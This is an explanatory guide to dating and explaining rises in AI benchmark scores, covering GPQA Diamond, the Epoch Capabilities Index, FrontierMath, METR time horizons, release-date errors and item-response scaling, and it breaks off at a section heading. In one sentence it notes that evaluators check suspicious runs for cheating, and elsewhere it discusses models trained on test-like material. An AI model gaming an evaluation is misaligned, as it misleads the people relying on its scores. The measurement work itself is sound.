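# How to date improvements on AI benchmarks and work out what caused them

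## What counts as an improvement, and what can cause one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, outside evaluators rerun the tests, and charts of the results over time are among the main evidence on how fast AI is improving. Scores may rise because the models got better, because someone spent more to run them, or because someone changed the test.

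### Scores, release dates and the frontier

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is a simple case. For each question, the evaluator sends the model a short instruction, the question and four possible answers. A program then finds the chosen letter in the model's reply and checks it against the key. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing should earn about 25%. Some models do worse. The research institute Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, which lost points by not putting its answers in the required form.

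A model's benchmark score depends partly on chance and on how the test is run. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, Epoch AI runs most models through GPQA Diamond 16 times and publishes the average with a standard error, which estimates how far chance may have moved the average. Averaging does not remove differences in how people run the test. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different evaluation settings but could not identify which ones were responsible, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and settings they used.

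Each model release is a point on a chart, with the date on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical one. The frontier is the best score that any model has reached by a given date, so it can only rise or stay flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 set the ECI frontier at 150.0 in August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September, which left the frontier unchanged. GPT-5 Pro raised it to 150.3 in October, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 in November. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released over four years, but only 17 of them set a new high, so anyone studying the frontier has very few data points.

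Percentage scores also have a ceiling. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Later in 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. The next model can gain at most two points, however much better it is. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates the models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* lists GPQA among the saturated benchmarks.

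Even well below the ceiling, equal gains in score don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a model that answers 6 out of 10 questions correctly is not 50% better at mathematics than one that answers 4. A claim that the pace of progress has doubled is about points per year on some chosen scale.

### A jump, a level shift and a change of pace

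Suppose that a new leading model comes out every three months, and that the first six score 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50. The line through them rises 2 points per release, or 8 points a year. Here are four ways in which the next four releases might go (all the numbers are invented):

| | Release 7 | Release 8 | Release 9 | Release 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 |
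| Jump | 60 | 54 | 56 | 58 |
| Level shift | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Change of pace | 54 | 58 | 62 | 66 |

A jump is a single model scoring well above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. In the second row, release 7 scores 60 where the trend predicted 52, so it is a year ahead of schedule, and the models after it fall back to the old line. In a level shift, the later models stay above the old line by the same amount, 8 points here, but scores climb no faster than before. A change of pace is a lasting change in how fast the frontier rises. In the last row, the rate goes from 8 points a year to 16, and release 7 barely stands out.

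When release 7 comes out, nobody can tell a lone jump from the start of a level shift, because both score 60. By release 10, the level shift and the change of pace have both reached 66, and only the releases in between distinguish them. The frontier, which records the best score so far, also hides the end of a jump. It would stay at 60 until the old line caught up at release 11, so a reader who saw only the frontier would see a jump followed by a year of stagnation.

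An analyst can test for a jump on the day a model is released by comparing its distance from the trend line with the usual scatter of earlier models around the line, allowing for uncertainty in the new score. A gap of 8 points is remarkable if past models landed within a point of the line, but not if they often missed it by 6. A level shift takes longer to establish because the analyst has to see whether later models stay about as far from the line.

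Testing for a change of pace means comparing two slopes, and a slope fitted to only a few scores is easily distorted by chance. If release 7 scored 52 and release 8 happened to score 56 instead of 54, the apparent pace between them would double from 2 points per release to 4.

The wrong test can also make one kind of change look like another. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break. This fit cannot represent a sudden step, so it would show a pure level shift as a steeper slope. For a later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI also tried two independent lines, which allow a step and a new slope together.

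Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, shows why waiting for later models matters. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the model appeared to be above the earlier trend, though the error bars were wide, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the change would continue with future models. When Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed, the score on that index was right on the trend of the Mythos era, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the safety document that Anthropic published with them. That is evidence against an isolated jump, but it doesn't show what caused the rise.

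### What can raise a score

Eight things can make a new score higher than an old one.

- More training compute: the developer spends more arithmetic operations on training. Meta released its Llama 2 models in several sizes on one day in July 2023, and the version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which took far more computation to train, scores 113.6 on the ECI against 98.4 for the version with 7 billion.
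- New methods: a better design or training procedure gets more out of the same compute. Epoch AI gives the example of the field's switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage at once.
- Better data: the model learns from cleaner or more useful material. A developer might filter the junk out of text collected from the web and add worked solutions to problems.
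- More inference compute: the finished model does more computation on each task. In a programming test run by the evaluator Vals.ai, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7% at its low effort setting, 82% at medium and 89.8% at high, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported.
- A better scaffold: the evaluator improves the software around the model, such as its tools, retries and prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, a change of scaffold alone moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.
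- Training aimed at the test: the developer drills the model on material like the benchmark's, or the questions themselves end up in the training data. Many models have had extra training on mathematical content that may overlap with the benchmark MATH Level 5, Epoch AI warns.
- A changed test: the name stays the same while the tasks or the grading change. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June 2026, when the index combined ten tests (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*), and 60 in July, when it combined nine.
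- Chance: the model has a lucky run. OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged anywhere from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond as Epoch AI varied the prompt and other settings, and the institute saw a similar spread when it changed nothing.

The size of that last effect can be estimated from the standard error of one run. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), provided that the questions are a fair sample of a larger pool. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error for a model that scores 77% is about 3 percentage points. A two-point gain on a single run is therefore weak evidence that the model improved.

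Which of the eight count as improvements depends on the claim being made. More training compute, new methods and better data all produce a more capable model. Researchers often express the benefit of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. Inference compute and scaffolds let people do more with a model without changing it. These are real gains for a user, but they cost money, and spending more does not always help. In the Vals.ai test, Opus 5's score fell to about 88% at its two most expensive settings, where it tended to write more complicated programs with more errors.

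Training aimed at the test is hard to classify. A model trained on mathematics problems may have improved at mathematics in general or only at problems of that type, and the benchmark score is the same either way. Epoch AI guesses that this should make readers more sceptical of fast progress, but only slightly, because models do carry over some of what they learn to other work. It gives no figure. A score that rises because the test changed or the run was lucky is not an improvement under any definition.

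### Reasoning models, and why timing does not settle the cause

A reasoning model is one trained to produce long intermediate working before its answer. On a mathematics problem, it may try one approach, find a mistake and start again before answering. OpenAI released the first public reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

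Epoch AI and others have estimated that progress sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI cautions that the label "reasoning" covers several developments from the same few months. Developers scaled up inference compute and used more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and their models began to write out their working. Any one of these changes, or a mixture, could explain a break in the trend in late 2024, and dating the break more exactly would not help much to tell them apart. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared measurement artefact may explain the apparent speed-up.

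Separating causes that arrive together requires a comparison that varies one and holds the others fixed. The Vals.ai test did this on a small scale. It ran the same model and changed only the effort setting, which isolates the effect of inference compute for one model on one benchmark. Nobody outside the companies can do the same for training, because they would have to rebuild the model with one ingredient removed.

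### Three questions, and who needs the answers

Someone who sees a surprising score has to ask whether anything changed, when, and why. It makes sense to ask in that order, because looking for what improved the model is wasted effort if the score rose only because someone corrected the grading script.

Forecasters need all three answers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd set out rival explanations for Mythos Preview's high scores on autonomous coding tasks. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a period behind its competitors. The company might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would fit the model's price, about five times higher. Models might be acquiring general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks. Or AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research.

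Different explanations for an acceleration lead to different forecasts. A one-off increase in compute brings later progress forward and cannot continue at the same rate, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep progress accelerating. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, catching up or extra compute. He estimated that something like human-level AI that rapidly improves itself was three to four years away on the existing trend, or one to two years away with an acceleration.

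AI companies have tied safety commitments to the same questions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years' worth into one. For Mythos Preview, the company divided the recent slope of its index by the earlier slope and got between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the break. Anthropic wrote that the measurement "does not, on its own, tell us why" the slope had increased. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, partly because interviews with its researchers traced the gains to human work done without significant help from AI. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the part it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. Outsiders can check the method behind the slope but largely have to take Anthropic's word about the cause.

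Governments have begun to act on AI capabilities before settling how to measure them. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over cybersecurity risks. Shakeel Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomed the intervention but complained that officials had no defined standards or benchmarks for what makes a model safe to release. By December, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*, OpenAI was offering the perplexity of its base models over time as a measure to help "pace the frontier". Perplexity here measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. A fall would indicate progress in that first stage, but the measure would miss most of what reinforcement learning, inference compute and scaffolds add afterwards.

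## Recording the scores and choosing which date to use

To find out when scores rose, an analyst needs a list of dated results. Most published lists use the model's release date, which is convenient because it is usually public. But a single result can have at least six dates, and they may be more than half a year apart.

### Six dates for one result

| Date | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| End of training | When did the developer have a model with this ability? |
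| First internal use | When could the model start helping the developer's own staff? |
| Announcement | When did the public learn about the model? |
| Public release | When could outsiders use it? |
| Paper | When could other researchers read about the method? |
| Test run | When did someone obtain this score, and with which version of the test? |

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model had finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and the company spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it. The adjustments included training on human feedback, which raised the model's average on multiple-choice exam questions only from 73.7% to 74.0%. So OpenAI probably had nearly all of GPT-4's exam ability in August 2022, although the public saw no scores until March 2023.

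August 2022 is the date to use for tracing the ability to a training method or a supply of chips. March 2023 is better for studying how GPT-4 affected schools or programmers, though it is slightly late because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of the model since February. The date of first internal use, which companies seldom publish, matters to anyone asking whether AI is speeding up AI research, since a developer's staff can work with a model for months before customers do.

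In 2026, developers withheld some models from general release for policy reasons. GPT-5.6 existed by June, when the White House told OpenAI to hold back its general release, but Epoch AI gives its release date as 9 July. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring without offering it to the general public. On 8 May, the evaluator METR added an early version of the model to the list in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On the same day, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

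Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI table has no row for Mythos Preview. The first Anthropic model on that year's frontier is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. An analyst can reasonably include unreleased models or leave them out, but has to make the same choice for every year. A record that counts unreleased models in 2026 but dates GPT-4 by its 2023 release will exaggerate the progress in between.

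### Why a release date is only a latest possible date

A new ability must have arisen by the date the developer released it, but the earliest possible date is harder to work out. The date of the developer's previous release can be used only if the developer had nothing better in house when that earlier model came out.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, although GPT-4 had finished training at least three months earlier. An analyst who assumed that the GPT-3.5 model was the company's best would have wrongly placed the origin of GPT-4's ability between that launch and GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023.

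Outside testers sometimes supply a better date. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved before the final one) a week before OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025. This makes the latest possible date only a week earlier, and a score from the checkpoint would not strictly be the released version's score.

The wait between training and release affects a trend's slope only if the wait changes. If every model waited seven months, the whole line would shift seven months later and keep the same slope. Suppose instead that two models finish training 12 months apart and the newer one scores 10 points higher. If the older model waits seven months and the newer one waits one month, their releases are six months apart, so progress of 10 points a year looks like 20. Outsiders rarely know the waits well enough to correct for them, but they can shift each model's date back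 by different plausible amounts and check whether their conclusion still holds.

### When two tables disagree about the release date

Epoch AI published a table of ECI scores with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, covering models released up to December 2025, and later published another with data from 1 September 2026. The dates given for several models differ between the two tables.

| Model | Older table | Newer table |
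|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 May 2024 | 27 September 2023 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 13 December 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | no row | 25 January 2024 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | two rows: 14 May and 24 September 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 9 April 2025 | 31 March 2025 |

Mistral AI released several versions of Mistral 7B. The newer table specifies v0.1, the original, but Epoch AI ran some of its own tests on v0.3, which came out in May 2024. The older table therefore probably lists the versions together under v0.3's release date.

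Epoch AI's list of scores by exact model version dates gemini-1.0-pro-001 to 15 February 2024, but Google had opened Gemini 1.0 Pro to developers on 13 December 2023. The February date seems to be for the numbered version and the December date for first availability. The February date could also be a placeholder, because in its separate database of AI models, Epoch AI enters the 15th of the month when it doesn't know the day, and 1 July when it knows only the year. The date field in that database may hold a publication, announcement or release date. Anyone who finds a model dated to the 15th or to 1 July should check the date against the developer's announcement.

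The date for GPT-4 Turbo in the newer ECI table looks like a mix-up between two previews of the model. METR's data, which Epoch AI reproduces, contains gpt-4-1106-preview, from 6 November 2023, and gpt-4-0125-preview, from 25 January 2024. The ECI table has the November name with the January date, which is 80 days late. METR also estimated different time horizons for the two previews, 8.6 minutes for November's and 5.4 minutes for January's, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

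None of these three models set a new high on the ECI, so correcting their dates doesn't change the frontier, but it would change other trends a lot. Mistral 7B scores 13 points higher than Llama 2-7B, which has about as many parameters and which Meta released on 18 July 2023. Small models took ten weeks to gain those 13 points if we use the September date for Mistral 7B, or ten months if we use the May date.

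Gemini 1.5 Pro matters more, because it was one of the 17 frontier models in the older table. That table lists it with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. In its list by exact version, Epoch AI gives the May version 126.4 and the 24 September version 132.3. The older table appears to combine September's score with May's date, so its frontier rises four points in 11 days and then stays flat until September.

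With the versions separated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the lead in June with a score of 130.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro never leads, because OpenAI's o1-mini scored above 136 twelve days before the September version appeared. The misplaced score falls just after April 2024, when Epoch AI estimated that the pace changed, so it may have affected that estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a frontier model, but its nine-day correction is too small to matter much.

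### Old models, missing years and unpublished scores

Evaluators often test a model long after its release. METR published results for o3 on the day the model came out, but added DeepSeek-V3 in June 2025, six months after its release. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

A score measured long after a model's release still belongs at the release date on a chart, as long as the model has not changed, because the test shows what the model could already do. The record should also include the test date, since the evaluator may have used a better scaffold than anyone had at release.

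The exact model version is essential when recording a score. In Epoch AI's newer table, GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 126.2 and GPT-4 from June 2023 scores 121.9. Someone who tested one of them months later and recorded only "GPT-4" could not tell which version the result was for.

Sometimes the original model is no longer available and evaluators test a substitute, which may be listed under either model's date. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, davinci-002 has the date 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, but OpenAI introduced davinci-002 in 2023 to replace the older GPT-3 models. The same data lists GPT-3.5 as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with that version's own release date of 18 September 2023, although the ECI table dates GPT-3.5 to 15 March 2022.

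Whether GPT-3.5 counts as a frontier model depends on which date is used. Its time horizon of about 36 seconds would have been a new high in March 2022, but by September 2023 GPT-4 had been out for six months, with a time horizon of more than five minutes.

The early years also have few comparable results. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it kept the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the start of its current trend comes from a different test. The doubling time was 196 days with either set of tasks. Google and DeepMind never publicly released PaLM and Gopher, respectively, so Epoch AI cannot test these models and must rely on the developers' reported scores.

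The ECI currently excludes models released before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. For its older analysis, Epoch AI accepted early models with only three scores, but it still found just two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it began the series in December 2021. The early estimates are very uncertain. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA described in a January 2022 paper but did not release, scores 110, with an interval from 94 to 127 that includes GPT-4's score.

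The starting point of a series can change its slope. In the older table, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 in March 2022, GPT-4 scores 125.8 a year later, and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.6 in February 2024. The frontier rises about 4 points a year between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, but only 0.8 points a year if the series starts at GPT-4, because GPT-4 was so far ahead when it came out.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only the scores that make a model look good. To offset this, it runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. Of the 59 benchmarks now in the index, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and takes results for 14 from developers' reports. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, so selective reporting could distort the early part of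 the trend most.

Picking the highest of several scores biases the result upward. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, to capture the upper end of its ability. If four settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the four will be about 3 points too high on average. If evaluators try more settings on newer models than on older ones, part of the apparent progress will come from the extra attempts.

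Independent evaluators also leave out some models. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. After the update of 8 May 2026, the list still had no result for GPT-5.5, whose Pro version had reached the highest ECI score to date in April.

### Four ways to prepare the frontier data

After choosing the dates, the analyst has to decide which models to chart and how much weight to give each one. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI prepared the same data in four ways.

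- Best on release: keep each model that scored strictly higher than every earlier one. Small, cheap models then cannot drag the line down.
- Named releases: keep the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drop minor variants. A developer with five variants has five chances of a lucky score, and this rule removes most of the extra chances.
- Daily maximum: give every day a value, namely the best score so far. A month with four new records then counts for no more than a month with none.
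- Daily interpolation: give every day a value, but draw a straight line from each record to the next. More frequent releases then don't look like faster progress.

The ECI records of late 2025 show how the methods differ. GPT-5 set a record on 7 August, GPT-5 Pro on 7 October (150.3) and Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November (153.1). The best-on-release method keeps all three. The named-releases method would presumably drop GPT-5 Pro as a variant and keep GPT-5.1, which came out on 13 November and scored 149.6. The daily methods turn the three records into 104 values, one for each day from 7 August to 18 November. For 28 October, halfway between the last two records, the daily maximum is 150.3 and the interpolated value is 151.7.

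Switching to more frequent releases can look like faster research. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year. If the developer releases its best model once a year, the daily maximum is 6 points behind the internal model on average. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The daily maximum gains an extra 5.5 points as it catches up, although research has gone no faster. Interpolation recovers the steady line under both schedules.

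Interpolation has drawbacks, too. No public model had the interpolated score of 151.7 on 28 October 2025, and nobody could have calculated that value until Gemini 3 Pro came out three weeks later, so the method is useful only in retrospect. Daily values also make the data look more plentiful than it is, because 104 values that depend on three models contain about as much information as three models do. When Epoch AI checked how stable its results were, it left out whole blocks of days, each a tenth of the data, instead of single days.

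Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four preparations, so they don't depend on how it weighted the releases. But all four use the same release dates, so a wrong date, or a change in how long developers wait before releasing, would affect them all.

### Public records of results

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, launched one of the early attempts at a general record of scores. EFF said there was no good single place to find the best results in machine learning. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) arranged the data in three levels: a problem, such as image classification; a metric for it, usually a test dataset; and measurements, each one system's score at a particular time.

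The tracker had a rule for papers with several versions. If the result was the same in every version, contributors were to use the date of the first. If a later version improved the score, they were to record the first score with the first date, or enter each version separately. Eckersley and Nasser admitted that nobody had checked this for roughly the first 100 entries. They asked contributors who checked a paper to cite its exact version, so that others could see which entries still needed work. Updates to the tracker stopped after 2017.

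Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and ranked their results, covered far more. Meta closed it without notice on 24–25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026) by Codesota, a would-be successor. The closure took 9,327 leaderboards offline. Copies survive, but Coursera notes that they contain nothing added since July 2025, so a frontier drawn from them will appear to stop then.

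In May 2026 an employee of the AI company Hugging Face started a revival of PapersWithCode under the same name. It held about 3,000 results a week after the launch (Niels, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*). AI fills in the details of papers that users submit, including their results, so a careful analyst will check each score against the paper.

Epoch AI's data is the most practical starting point for current language models. The index covers 264 models, and Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers the underlying results as a spreadsheet file or through a Python library, free to reuse with credit. Epoch AI estimates all the scores in the index together, so new results can change an old model's score. Llama 2-7B, for example, went from 94.5 in the older table to 98.4 in the newer one. An analyst should therefore save a copy of the data and record the download date.

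### A template for one entry

An entry should keep every known date in its own field and give the source for any uncertain date. If a date is missing, "unknown" is better than a guess, because readers soon mistake a guess for a fact. The example uses GPT-4's time horizon from the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | gpt-4-0314 |
| Benchmark and version | METR time horizon, version 1.0 |
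| Score and uncertainty | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 9.7) |
| Who ran the test | METR |
| Scaffold, settings and number of runs | To be copied from METR's documentation |
| End of training | August 2022, from OpenAI's technical report |
| First internal use | Unknown |
| Announcement | 14 March 2023 |
| Public release | 14 March 2023 |
| Paper | March 2023 |
| Test run | Unknown; METR first published time horizons in March 2025 |
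| Earliest date for the ability | Unknown |
| Latest date for the ability | 14 March 2023, or August 2022 if the later adjustments did not add to it |
| Source of the score | Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, with the day of download |

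## Putting results from different benchmarks on one scale

A dated record shows the order in which models reached their scores, but not how fast they were improving, because a benchmark can only be used to distinguish models within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 was far better than the original GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o3 is stronger than o1, yet both would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to explain why no single benchmark can track progress for long. Its method, which Epoch AI now uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

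### One equation for models and benchmarks

The method assigns one number to each model, its capability C, and two to each benchmark, a difficulty D and a slope α. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ is the sigmoid, or logistic, function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. It is steep if the questions are similarly hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy questions with very hard ones.

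The equation comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Examiners normally apply it to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because only overall scores are available for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence on the results, even though the questions would be the same.

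This example uses an invented benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.0. The first three capabilities below are the paper's estimates for real models, at high effort where a model has that setting.

| Model | Release | Capability | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 28% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 93% |
| Imaginary successor | – | 3.16 | 99% |

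For GPT-4o, the calculation is 4 × (1.77 − 2.0) = −0.92, and σ(−0.92) is 0.28. Going from GPT-4o to o1 increases capability by 0.51 units and adds 47 percentage points. The imaginary successor to GPT-5 is also 0.51 units better than GPT-5, but it gains only 6 points because the curve is flatter there.

On the capability scale, progress was about a third slower between o1 and GPT-5 than between GPT-4o and o1. Raw scores exaggerate this slowdown, which makes them misleading about when progress happened. They rose by about 6.5 points a month in the earlier period and about 2.3 in the later one, a drop of almost two-thirds.

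The same progress can also look faster on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the rise from 20% to 80% takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

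### Fitting the scale

Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores out of a possible 6,802 for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method works because different benchmarks have scores for some of the same models.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the first, so its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the second, so its capability is one unit below. The second benchmark is therefore two units harder. Model B has taken only the second and scores 73%, so it must be two units more capable than A. It would probably score about 95% on the first.

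With real data the links are inconsistent, so a computer looks for the values that fit all the scores best overall. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so nothing in it forces newer or larger models to rank higher.

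The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, because the differences between them would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which leaves 253 numbers to estimate.

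The current ECI uses the same equation but fits it with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch AI publishes the average of those values and a 90% interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so those two models have no error bars, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

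The paper's estimates can be converted to ECI points using the same two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 in the paper and GPT-5 scores 2.65. This difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 23.8 points.

| Model | Paper's estimate | Converted to ECI points | ECI table of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 129.0 | 128.8 |
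| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

A different fitting method and almost a year of new data changed these models' scores by less than two points, equivalent to about a month and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

### How much one number can capture

A single number cannot describe everything a model does well or badly. To check how much it misses, Ho and colleagues compared predicted scores with actual ones. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

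The estimated pace of progress depends little on which benchmarks are included. With all of them, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data comes from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

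The flat top of the curve causes similar trouble for anyone dating a strong model. In Epoch AI's current method, the expected scatter in a score is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the predicted score and s is the scatter at 50%. Dividing by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), converts this into uncertainty about capability:

uncertainty in capability ≈ 2s / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

Suppose s is 10 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. We can then estimate a model's ECI to within about 1.9 points, or seven weeks of progress, from a score near 50%, but only to within 4.4 points, or almost four months, from a score near 95%. For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's range. Researchers may need harder benchmarks to place a new model that scores near the maximum on all the existing ones.

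### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same equation, but METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long it takes skilled people, instead of inferring it from the models' scores. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on the tasks:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β is the slope and h is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

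The tasks come from three collections: very short software actions, longer software tasks and research engineering problems. In January 2026, version 1.1 increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software. The additional long tasks help measure strong models, because a time horizon of several hours depends heavily on the few tasks near that length. The update changed individual estimates but not the long-run trend.

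Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale agrees with METR's. They took the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon and used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They kept the rest to check the predictions, and R² was 0.85. The formula, with the time horizon in minutes, is:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

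The formula gives GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, a time horizon of 3.8 minutes, while METR's original estimate was 5.4. The difference is about half a doubling, or two months at the paper's pace of progress. In the formula, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a similar figure of roughly 5 points per doubling when the index launched.

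Most individual benchmarks predicted time horizons less well. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but a close fit is easy to get with only about ten models.

Both measures rise over time, and any two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated, so an R² of 0.85 is good evidence only that the two scales put models from different years in roughly the same order. The scales could still disagree on a jump worth three months of progress.

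### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

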